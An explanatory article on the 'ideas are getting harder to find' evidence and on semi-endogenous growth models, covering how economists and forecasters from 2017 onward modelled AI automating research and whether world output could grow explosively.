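# "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" and semi-endogenous growth models in AI forecasting, 2017 to 2021

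## The finding that ideas are getting harder to find, and the growth model behind it

Output per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, and better technology accounts for most of the rise since the 1950s. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reported that this growth takes far more research than it used to, and that growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Charles Jones, one of the paper's four authors, had published a growth model in 1995 that fits this pattern. Between 2017 and 2021, economists and forecasters used the same model to ask whether the world economy could grow many times faster than it ever has if machines took over research.

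### Growth models and total factor productivity

A growth model is a small set of equations that links output to workers, machines and technology, and from which a growth rate follows. Most begin with a production function, such as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings), L is labour, and α, usually about a third, is the weight on capital. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour. Statisticians can't observe A directly, so they calculate how much output growth capital and labour account for and attribute the rest to growth in A. If capital grows by 3% a year and labour by 1%, the two account for about 1.7 points of growth (a third of 3 plus two-thirds of 1). If output grows by 3%, TFP growth is therefore about 1.3%.

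Each additional machine for the same workers adds less output than the last, so lasting growth in output per person requires growth in A. The source of that growth differs between models. In Robert Solow's model of the 1950s, the modeller sets the growth rate of A. Economists call this exogenous growth because its source lies outside the model.

Paul Romer's 1990 model is the classic endogenous growth model. In it, people do research, research produces ideas, and A is the stock of those ideas. Jones (2023), in the lecture slides *How I Work and Other Random Points*, uses computers to show how ideas differ from objects. One more computer makes one worker more productive, and a million workers need a million computers, but any number of people can use a new spreadsheet program or drought-resistant seed at once. Doubling the workers and machines therefore doubles output without any new ideas,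 and doubling the ideas as well more than doubles output.

Romer assumed that the growth rate of A is proportional to the number of researchers. A fixed number of researchers then produces exponential growth indefinitely. Doubling their number doubles the growth rate, so a government can permanently raise the growth rate by permanently subsidising research.

### Jones's equation

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, checked this implication against the record of the industrial economies and found that it does not hold. The number of researchers had risen greatly while growth stayed roughly flat, where Romer's equation implies that growth should have risen in step. Jones kept research as the source of growth and changed how ideas arrive:

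new ideas per year = θ × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for laboratories duplicating one another's work in parallel, so that twice the researchers may produce less than twice the ideas. With λ at 0.75, doubling R raises the flow of ideas by 68%. The exponent φ (phi) describes how the ideas already found affect the search for new ones. At φ = 1, the equation is Romer's. Between 0 and 1, old ideas still help researchers, though less than in proportion to their number. Below 0, old ideas make new ones harder to find, because earlier researchers have already found the easy ones.

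Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

β (beta) measures the extent of diminishing returns to research. Research productivity is the growth rate of A divided by research effort, and with λ set to 1 it equals θ × A^(−β). If β is above zero, it falls as A rises. For A to grow at a constant rate, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which requires

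growth of A = λ × growth of R ÷ β

or, with λ at 1, the growth of research effort divided by β. If research effort grows by 4% a year and β is 2, A grows by 2% a year. If research effort stays level, A keeps rising, but its growth rate sinks towards zero.

The number of researchers cannot exceed the population, so in the long run R can grow no faster than the population. This is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth and other quantities that economists usually take as given. The model is called "semi-endogenous" because research produces the growth, but something outside the model sets its long-run rate. A research subsidy still makes the economy richer than it would have been, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate. Jones attributes only about 0.3 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s to population growth. Much of the rest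 came from sources that must end, such as a rising share of people in research, so by default the model predicts a slowdown.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods, fits all three families of growth model into Jones's equation. In exogenous growth models, β and λ are both zero. In Romer's model, β is zero and λ is 1, and in Jones's, both are above zero.

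### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

If Romer's equation is right, research productivity is constant. To test this, Bloom and colleagues needed measures of growth and research effort. They measured effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of men with a college degree. The result, which they call the "effective number of researchers", is how many such people the money could hire. It differs from a head count because R&D spending also covers equipment.

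As a country grows richer, it spends more on research even if the number of researchers stays the same. If spending were corrected only for consumer prices, research productivity would therefore appear to fall even in Romer's model. Dividing spending by wages removes this effect. It also gives less weight to less talented recruits, provided that they earn less.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares TFP growth in the whole American economy, decade by decade, with investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but includes software, books and films. Effective research had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from research effort rising without raising growth. The slowdown in TFP growth contributes less than a factor of two. At this pace research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the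 country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant.

This was Jones's 1995 point with newer data, and critics already had an answer to it. In the late 1990s Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and others had observed that a larger economy also makes more kinds of products. If ten times as many researchers spread themselves over ten times as many products, each product has the same number of researchers as before, and Romer's equation could hold within every product line while appearing to fail in the total. Jones gives this objection as the reason for writing the 2017 paper. Answering it meant looking inside single product lines, and so the authors turned to case studies. The main results of Bloom and colleagues are these:

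| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 times higher | 41 times lower | 3.4 |
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | 18 times higher | 18 times lower | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23 times higher | 52 times lower | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3 times higher | 12 times lower | 4.5 |
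| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23 times higher | 19 times lower | 6.3 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6.1 times higher | 12 times lower | 6.8 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 11 times higher | 3.8 times lower | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7 times higher | about 1.7 times higher | −0.9 |
| All cancers, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14 times higher | 4.8 times lower | n/a |
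| All cancers, by publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5 times higher | 1.2 times lower | n/a |
| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24 times higher | 25 times lower | n/a |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | 3.8 times higher | 9.2 times lower | 1.1 |

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats that pace as constant and adds up the relevant research of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers. The finding that sustaining the pace takes more research is secure, but the estimate that it takes 18 times as much is far less certain. The factor is 8 under the narrowest count across all firms and 347 for Intel alone, because Intel was a tiny company in 1971. A January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues put the factor at more than 75, and the fall in research productivity for the whole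 economy at 48-fold. A critic on the blog Nintil noted how strongly Intel affects the variants that focus on it, and asked whether some companies had just become worse at research.

The crop results also depend on what counts as research. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research productivity fell most steeply when only seed breeding is counted. When research on pesticides and herbicides is included, cotton's research productivity instead rose by 1.3% a year.

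Without spending figures by disease, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical research effort by the number of publications or clinical trials, and results by years of life saved. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. Research productivity for cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder. For new drugs, research effort rose about ninefold. Approvals per effective researcher fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a fivefold fall by 2014.

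Case studies may be unrepresentative, so the last body of evidence comes from American companies listed on the stock market, using growth in sales, market value or employment as a proxy for ideas. Research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average. This is the weakest of the measures, since sales can grow for many reasons, and the main sample leaves out every decade in which a firm shrank. When those firms are included, with their growth set at 1%, research productivity still falls nearly eightfold over three decades. Individual firms vary widely. Of the 1,712 firms tracked across two decades, 22% had rising research productivity, but only 3% had the roughly constant research productivity that Romer's equation requires.

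All these figures assume that λ is 1. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also reports results with λ at 0.75. The declines are then roughly a quarter smaller, the half-life for the whole economy is 17 years instead of 13, and the result for all cancers by publications is a slight rise instead of a decline.

### Why chips have the lowest β

Research productivity fell faster in chips (6.8% a year) than in the economy as a whole (about 5%), but it fell less in chips relative to the growth of A. Bloom and colleagues measure this with β, the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of A. For chips, β is about 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2. For the economy, it is about 5 ÷ 1.5, which is more than 3.

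The β for chips can be checked against the measured rise in research effort. Chip density grew 35% a year, compounded continuously, which is a doubling every two years. Over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014, that multiplied density by roughly three million. Three million to the power 0.2 is about 20, and using the unrounded β of 0.194 gives 18, which matches the measured rise. Each doubling of density meant the next one took only about 15% more research effort. For the economy, with a β of 3.4, one doubling of A means each further percentage point of growth takes more than ten times as much.

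Research productivity in chips fell fast because chips improved so much, even though each improvement made the next only slightly harder. Nearly every other industry uses chips, so demand for better ones kept growing, and companies kept adding researchers despite the falling return. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept the 18-fold figure for chips in the journal version. According to Erdil and colleagues, the β for the whole economy in that version is 3.1.

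### What counts as an idea

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as something that raises A by a fixed percentage. A researcher who lifts output from 100 to 101 and another who lifts it from 1,000 to 1,010 have each had one idea. Bloom and colleagues call this definition convenient, and concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment from 2017, asked why exponential growth should be the benchmark.

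For chips, whether research productivity fell or rose depends on whether progress is measured in percentages or absolute numbers. The number of transistors that the industry adds to a chip each year rose about three-million-fold while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher now adds far more transistors. This fits a β below 1, which means that φ is positive and old ideas still help researchers find new ones. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by both measures. At 1.5% growth a year, A has only about tripled since the 1930s while research rose 23-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher fell too. The drug figures don't depend on percentages, because "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts drug approvals.

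Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to the timing in Bloom and colleagues' measure as well as its units. The measure divides growth by research in the same period, but research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years and also goes out of date. This year's harvest, for example, depends heavily on breeding programmes from earlier decades. They work mainly from American agriculture, where the records are good. They accept that research effort has risen much faster than productivity, but dispute that this shows ideas are getting harder to find. Such a lag can distort the size of a decline, especially when research spending is growing quickly, but it is harder to see how it could produce a 41-fold fall over some eighty years.

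TFP is itself a doubtful measure of ideas. Because it is calculated as a remainder, it includes every error in the other terms and anything else that changes output, such as unmeasured improvements in education or workers moving to jobs that make better use of their talents. Erdil and colleagues give China as an example of how much estimates can differ. One study estimates that Chinese TFP grew by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, but the figure is near zero in a dataset that uses a different output series.

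### How uncertain β is

The same survey contains the most careful check on the number. Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation, with random shocks added, to Bloom and colleagues' American data for 1948 to 2014, letting both β and λ vary. They estimated β at 5.4, with a standard error of about 2.5, and λ at 1.3, with a standard error above 0.8. Values of β from near zero to 10 are compatible with these results.

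λ and β are hard to estimate separately because TFP and research effort both rose fairly smoothly over the period, with a correlation of 0.974. A high β with a high λ therefore fits the data about as well as a low β with a low λ. By the survey's rule of thumb, 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for distinguishing the two cases. The data allow an estimate only of the ratio λ ÷ β, at about 0.25, and even that requires assuming that λ is above zero.

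The estimate of β depends heavily on that assumption. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that λ is zero, in which case research effort as measured here would have no effect on TFP. The belief that more researchers brought more American growth therefore has to rest on other grounds. There are such grounds, since it would be strange if research had nothing to do with technology, but they do not provide a value for β.

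The survey also shows that simply dividing one growth rate by another can give a wrong estimate. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has frequent data on both efficiency and the volume of testing. Dividing the growth rates gave a λ ÷ β of 2.4, while the full model gave 0.83. The simple method failed here because inputs and outputs did not both grow steadily, as it requires.

### Growth or ideas?

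Some more recent critics accept that growth per researcher has fallen but deny that a shortage of ideas is the cause. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) examined separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. They used patents as their measure of ideas and linked American patents from 1977 onwards to Census Bureau records on private firms.

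They found no decline in the first link. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose across all firms, as did patents that later inventors cited or built on. Among listed companies, the simple count of patents per dollar fell, which may be why earlier researchers saw a decline. When a firm raised its R&D by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% at the end. Firms whose patent stock grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this second link did not weaken either. The growth that firms had in common, regardless of their patenting, did fall.

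How much this overturns depends on β. In Jones's equation, the number of new ideas per researcher is proportional to A^φ, so it rises over time whenever φ is above zero (β below 1). Rising patents per research dollar therefore contradict a β of 3, if patents are a fair count of ideas, but are compatible with a semi-endogenous model with a small β. Patents may not be a fair count. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the unpatented ones could be more important for growth and harder to find.

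If ideas are as plentiful as ever, something else must explain the missing growth. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 Asterisk essay on an earlier version of the patent study, attributes it to markets. It argues that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones, and that lagging firms no longer catch up with the leaders as they once did. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may spread less between firms. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in which average research productivity falls as people less suited to research move into it, and stops falling when they stop moving in. Bloom and colleagues had also allowed for other causes, including companies doing research to defend a market position and a relative decline in public funding for basic science.

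None of these explanations has yet displaced the others, and they have different implications for AI. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, points out that if the constraint is lower gains per researcher, enough AI researchers would overcome it. If the constraint is in bringing inventions to market, adding researchers does much less.

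## 2017: growth models in which machines do the research

In Jones's equation, steady growth needs ever more researchers, and the size of the population limits how many there can be. The number of machines isn't limited in this way, because a richer economy can build more of them. Weeks after the working paper by Bloom and colleagues came out, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applied the equation to an economy in which machines do the research. Charles Jones, who had also co-written the Bloom paper, wrote it with Philippe Aghion, an economist of innovation, and Benjamin Jones, who had studied why research takes scientists longer than it used to.

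### Moving tasks from people to machines

Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that is at least 200 years old. Producing anything requires many tasks. People do some and capital does the rest, and automation moves tasks from people to capital. Let *a* be the share of goods-producing tasks that machines do, and *b* the share of research tasks that they do.

Joseph Zeira had built a model of this kind in 1998. In its simplest form, a is the exponent on capital:

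Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

This is the usual Cobb-Douglas production function, with a in place of α. In the long run, the growth rate of output per worker is the growth rate of A divided by (1 − a). If A grows by 1% a year, output per worker grows by 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks, and by 3% when they do two-thirds. Output per worker grows faster than A because people invest part of the extra output from better technology in more machines, which raise output again. Capital is therefore an accumulable input, meaning that its quantity rises when output rises.

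Zeira's model implies that as automation spreads, growth should speed up and capital's share of income should rise. Neither happened in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that new tasks for people may appear as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead changed the assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another.

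### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Tasks are substitutes if the elasticity is above one, so plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. They are complements if it is below one, and a shortage of any task then limits total output. Cobb-Douglas is the borderline case, with an elasticity of exactly one.

Suppose machines do half the tasks and people do the other half, and the machines' productivity grows without limit while the people's stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output can at most double. With an elasticity of 1, output can rise without limit, but a hundredfold increase in the machines' work raises it only tenfold. With an elasticity of 2, output rises nearly in proportion to the machines' work, and the economy could produce output without people.

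Aghion and colleagues argue for an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, which means that essential tasks that are hard to improve limit growth. The idea goes back to William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly grow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

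When tasks are complements, automation has much the same effect as making people more productive. Each time the number of tasks left to people halves, twice as many people can work on each one. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, output can grow at a steady rate. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines end up doing almost every task, yet capital's share of income levels off at about a third, because machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend most of their income on what only people can do.

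That simulation shows how long-running automation could be compatible with steady growth, but it leaves out every other kind of technical progress. If the machines also improve, growth in the model is generally no longer steady. Aghion and colleagues also assume the pace of automation rather than derive it.

### Automating research

To study research on its own, the same paper assumes that people make all the goods, while people and machines share the work of finding ideas. The outcome then depends on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

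If research tasks are complements, a one-time rise in b raises the level of A but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, because machines keep accumulating and the human tasks soon become the constraint again. For example, if machines take over half of all research tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, the remaining researchers become as effective as four times their number. With β at 3.1, A ends up about 56% higher than it would have been. Growth rises permanently only in Romer's model, where β is zero.

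With an elasticity of one, a one-time rise in b raises long-run growth. With an elasticity above one, researchers are no longer essential, and Aghion and colleagues find that growth explodes under fairly general conditions even without further automation. Since growth has not exploded, they take an elasticity below one as the natural case.

If automation continues, with machines taking over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, the formula for long-run growth gains a term:

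growth of A = (growth from automation + growth of researchers) ÷ β

A fixed number of researchers can now sustain exponential growth, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

The formula holds only while machines remain plentiful relative to the researchers' growing effectiveness. This condition is always met if β is below 1, but at higher values it limits how much automation can raise growth. If β is 3.1 and the population and the number of researchers both grow by 1% a year, A grows by 0.32% a year without automation. Automation can raise that to about 0.48%, after which a shortage of machines holds research back. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of such models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find nearly the same ceiling when machines do all the research but people still make the goods.

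These are long-run rates, and growth could be much faster during the transition. Trammell and Korinek point out that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software became as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the chips' total computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months. Research effort could therefore rise steeply for some time before the supply of machines limited it.

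### Two types of explosion and four examples

Writers on AI use "singularity" to mean several things, and Aghion and colleagues distinguish two of them. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. They give four examples of how AI could lead to one or the other.

In the first example, machines do all the work of producing goods, so that output is simply A × K. The growth rate is then

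growth of A + (share of output invested × A) − depreciation

The middle term rises with A, so steady technical progress produces a Type I explosion. The explosion can be gradual, since at 1% technical progress a year the middle term takes about 70 years to double. Trammell and Korinek consider this the most robust route to much faster growth, because when machines can build machines, the supply of human labor no longer limits production.

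The second example automates all of research and leaves goods production to people. More ideas raise output, which funds more machines, which produce more ideas. Aghion and colleagues show that this leads to a Type II explosion if φ is above zero (equivalently, if β is below 1). They explain it with a simplified equation in which the growth rate of A is proportional to A^φ, so the explosion comes after 1 ÷ (φ × the initial growth rate) years. If φ is 0.5 and growth starts at 2%, the explosion comes after 100 years. Growth reaches only 4% after 50 years but 20% after 90.

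The third example assumes Cobb-Douglas production of both goods and research, and needs only partial automation of each. The fourth begins with an AI that improves itself. Aghion and colleagues separate cognitive tasks from physical ones, and let the AI's cognitive ability grow faster the higher it already is. Its ability then becomes infinite in a finite time, but if physical tasks are essential, this adds only modestly to the production of goods. Output would explode only if the superintelligence could keep improving physical work without limit.

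### The condition for an explosion with partial automation

In the third example, the equation for goods is Zeira's, and the equation for ideas gives machines the exponent b:

growth of A = constant × K^b × A^(−β)

The number of people is fixed, so it is part of the constant. Trammell and Korinek give a short derivation of the condition for an explosion:

1. Suppose that capital stays in proportion to output. Then K is proportional to A × K^a, and therefore to A^(1/(1−a)).
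2. Putting this into the equation for ideas makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(b/(1−a) − β).
3. If that exponent is positive, every increase in A raises the growth rate, and the result is a Type II explosion. If it is zero, growth is steady. If it is negative, growth slows down unless the population grows.

The condition for an explosion is therefore

b ÷ (1 − a) > β

Suppose β is 3.1, as in Bloom and colleagues. If all research is automated (b = 1) but only a third of goods-producing tasks are (a = 1/3), the left side of the condition is 1 ÷ (2/3), or 1.5. This is less than half of 3.1, so growth does not explode. A 1% rise in A eventually brings 1.5% more capital, which in turn raises A by 1.5 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.5%. Each round of feedback is about half the size of the last, so the process fades. With b at 1, the feedback sustains itself only if a exceeds about 0.68.

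Neither group of economists published this calculation, which only illustrates what their two results imply together. It takes λ as 1. For other values of λ, the number that b ÷ (1 − a) must exceed is β ÷ λ, and estimates of that ratio vary widely:

| Source of the estimate | β ÷ λ | a must exceed, if b = 1 | a must exceed, if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, Bloom and colleagues | 0.2 | no minimum | no minimum |
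| US economy, Ekerdt and Wu | 1.7 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| US economy, Bloom and colleagues | 3.1 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| US economy, Erdil and colleagues | 4 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Ekerdt and Wu's figure excludes the effect of less able people moving into research. Trammell and Korinek argue that this figure may suit AI better, since a laboratory can run many copies of its most capable model. The chip figure would apply only if chips were all that research needed and the chip industry had not benefited from ideas found elsewhere.

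In a Cobb-Douglas economy, a is also capital's share of income, now about a third. For a to pass 0.68, that share would have to double, which would show up in national statistics. Assuming Cobb-Douglas production also favours an explosion. When the elasticity of substitution is below one, Aghion and colleagues find that an explosion requires machines to take over every task. Most evidence for today's economy points to an elasticity between capital and labour of one or less. Tom Davidson nevertheless built his 2021 report on the same feedback between output, research and ideas, because a sufficiently capable AI might do every task.

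The derivation above is a shortcut that assumes capital stays in proportion to output, which is not true while growth is accelerating. The published chapter contained a longer proof, but one step was wrong. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, so the condition still holds. In notes on his own copy of the chapter, Charles Jones credits Trammell and links to another proof by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) reproduces that proof, which came from a conversation in December 2025. The proof replaces K and A with K^(1−a) and A^β, which removes the diminishing returns from each equation and leaves only the feedback between the two. Jones had long suspected that a cleaner argument existed, and wrote that he wished he had found this one in 2017.

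### Objections to a singularity

Aghion and colleagues raise several objections to their own examples. One is that some essential task may never be automated. If tasks are complements, one such task is enough to rule out a growth explosion, though growth could still be faster than today.

A second objection is that ideas may get harder to find. If φ is zero or negative, growth slows even after machines have taken over all research, and the paper cites Bloom and colleagues among the evidence for a low φ. By that evidence, growth in the second example would not explode. But ideas can become harder to find for two reasons, and only the second clearly applies to machines. The first is what Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge. He argued in 2009 that as knowledge accumulates, each researcher must learn more before adding to it. An AI that can take in far more of what is known may escape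 this burden. The second reason is that earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, and write that AI might help the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond".

A β estimated from human research could therefore be too high for machines. Trammell and Korinek add that human brains exchange information slowly, while one large AI system might combine many ideas at once. They also give reasons machine research could disappoint. Some experiments must be done in sequence, so extra researchers add little beyond a certain point. Research may also depend on data that only real economic activity produces, in which case millions of virtual researchers would have to wait for those data.

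Even when machines do everything, the tasks that are hardest to improve can hold back growth. If a superintelligence made productivity unlimited in some tasks, the remaining ones would determine total output. Computers became more than 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, while power stations improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can become. Aghion and colleagues see computing as a possible warning, because its enormous progress did not speed up economic growth.

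The strength of this objection depends on which weak links last. Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will be among them soon. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which the Earth receives it from sunlight. If resources had a fixed Cobb-Douglas share of 5%, a could still rise to 0.95. The left side of the condition would then be 20 × b, which exceeds 3.1 once machines do about 16% of research. But resources might be harder to replace than Cobb-Douglas allows, in which case growth could accelerate for a long time and eventually slow down.

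The last objection is about incentives. An innovator earns profits only until another innovation replaces the product. Aghion and colleagues describe innovations that need two steps, one done by machines and the other by people. If AI makes the machine step almost instantaneous, each new product becomes obsolete almost at once, so nobody has a reason to pay for the human step, and growth fades away. They also point out that this result fails easily. Growth can still explode if machines can do both steps, and if speeding up the machine step costs money, firms will stop paying for it before it destroys their profits.

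### Weak links in Jones's later work

Charles Jones returned to the question nine years later in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but expects weak links to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one had in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to do tasks such as deciding which hypothesis to test. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), one of the essay's illustrative calculations has AI replace all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%.

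American growth stayed near its long-run 2% a year through electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. In an interview that McDowell (2026) published, Jones attributed this to a succession of major technologies, each with diminishing returns. Improvements to electricity, for example, become harder to find after a few decades, and growth would have slowed if another major technology had not arrived. He said AI might be the next one and only keep growth at 2%, but he also saw no reason why growth could not be significantly faster within 25 years.

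Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The pace of automation was an assumption in the 2017 model, but here new ideas lead to automation, which in turn helps to find new ideas. From past growth, they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of American TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. These results rest partly on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when.

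They then ran the model forward. If AI continues the pattern of the private economy as a whole, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead begins to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. Both versions base their pace of automation on the past, so an AI that could learn any task a person can do might automate those last tasks sooner than in either version.

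## 2020: Roodman's model of 12,000 years of growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out in theory how automation could affect growth. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) examined whether the mathematical shape of past growth reveals anything about future growth. He took on the question for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder of AI safety work whose choice of causes depended partly on how different the future might be from the present.

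The conventional forecast is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and income per person in the richest countries grows steadily. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman calls this an inside view because it starts from the particulars of the present. He contrasts it with an outside view, a forecast from the historical record alone. That record shows growth speeding up over 12,000 years.

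### Where the equation came from

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a single curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. Crowding slows growth in most animal populations, but they argued that a larger human population might grow faster because people can communicate and join forces against nature. In their best fit, the growth rate rose almost exactly in proportion to population. The curve matched the estimates to within about 7% and reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years.

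Michael Kremer offered an economic explanation for the pattern in 1993, in which more people have more ideas, better technology raises output, and higher output supports more people. His population figures went back a million years. In 2000 Robin Hanson described the long history of total output as a series of exponential growth phases, each much faster than the last. He suggested that in the next phase the economy would double in a matter of days.

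Roodman kept von Foerster's equation and Kremer's feedback, but like Hanson he applied them to output, or gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy in a year:

growth rate of GWP = s × GWP^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is zero. If B is positive, growth is superexponential, which means the percentage growth rate rises over time.

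Any positive B sends output to infinity at a finite date. Suppose B is 0.55. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If the first takes 20 years, the second takes about 14, the third 9 and the fourth 6. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 63 years. In general,

years until infinity = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

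This is the formula that gave 100 years in Aghion and colleagues' example of fully automated research, with B in place of φ.

### Adding randomness and fitting the model

Plagues, wars and inventions have lasting effects on output. If growth depends on the size of the economy, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and could delay an industrial revolution by centuries. To allow for this, Roodman borrowed mathematics that financial economists use to price stock options. In his model, output changes at every instant by a predictable amount plus a random amount, and both affect all later output.

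His model has four unknowns: s, B, a constant rate of decay and the size of the random shocks. He chose the values that made the recorded history most probable, calculating the probability of each data point given the one before it. The data start in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and end at $73.6 trillion in 2019. For the years after 1950, he preferred one figure per decade, because annual figures mix long-run growth with booms and recessions. The oldest figures have about a third as much weight in the fit as modern ones.

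Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When he ran 10,000 simulated histories from the same starting point, actual GWP mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles. The simulations differ greatly in when they reach infinity. Of the 20 he plotted, one does so by 3000 BCE, and some have not by 5000 CE.

When the model starts from 2019, its median year for explosion, meaning infinite output, is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range covers the imprecision of the fit but not the chance that the equation is wrong. With other starting dates and with annual or ten-yearly data, the median falls between 2041 and 2073. The model gives odds of 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes, though Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible.

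He also checked how well the model predicts each data point from earlier data alone. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model expected from history up to 1700, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four data points since 1990 are all low. The size of these misses is easy to see by putting his estimates of s and B into the equation, without the random part:

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth from the equation, at the period's starting GWP |
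|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 CE | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5% | 6.0% |

High and low values come in runs, but they would be scattered at random if the model were right. The runs suggest that the industrial revolution was a real break with the past and that something has since held growth back.

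### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman does not forecast infinite output. He thinks a model that reaches infinity is no longer accurate, because something it omits has started to matter. For instance, inventions take time to spread, so real growth cannot accelerate without limit, though output could still become enormous. Energy from the sun and the earth's interior is also limited, and people change their behaviour as circumstances change.

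In one simulation, Roodman added natural resources that production uses up and that renew slowly. Output took off as before, then exhausted the resources and fell almost to zero. He therefore takes the model's projection of infinite output as evidence that the world economy is unstable. It might shoot upwards, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse, and he thinks economists are usually too confident in steady growth.

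### How growth can speed up while ideas get harder to find

Accelerating growth seems to conflict with Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity has fallen steeply. Roodman considers the conflict "somewhat more apparent than real", based on a second model with several inputs and no randomness. In this model, technology, capital, population and skills all grow from reinvested output. In Solow's model, by contrast, technology and population grow at fixed rates set outside the model, which keeps growth steady.

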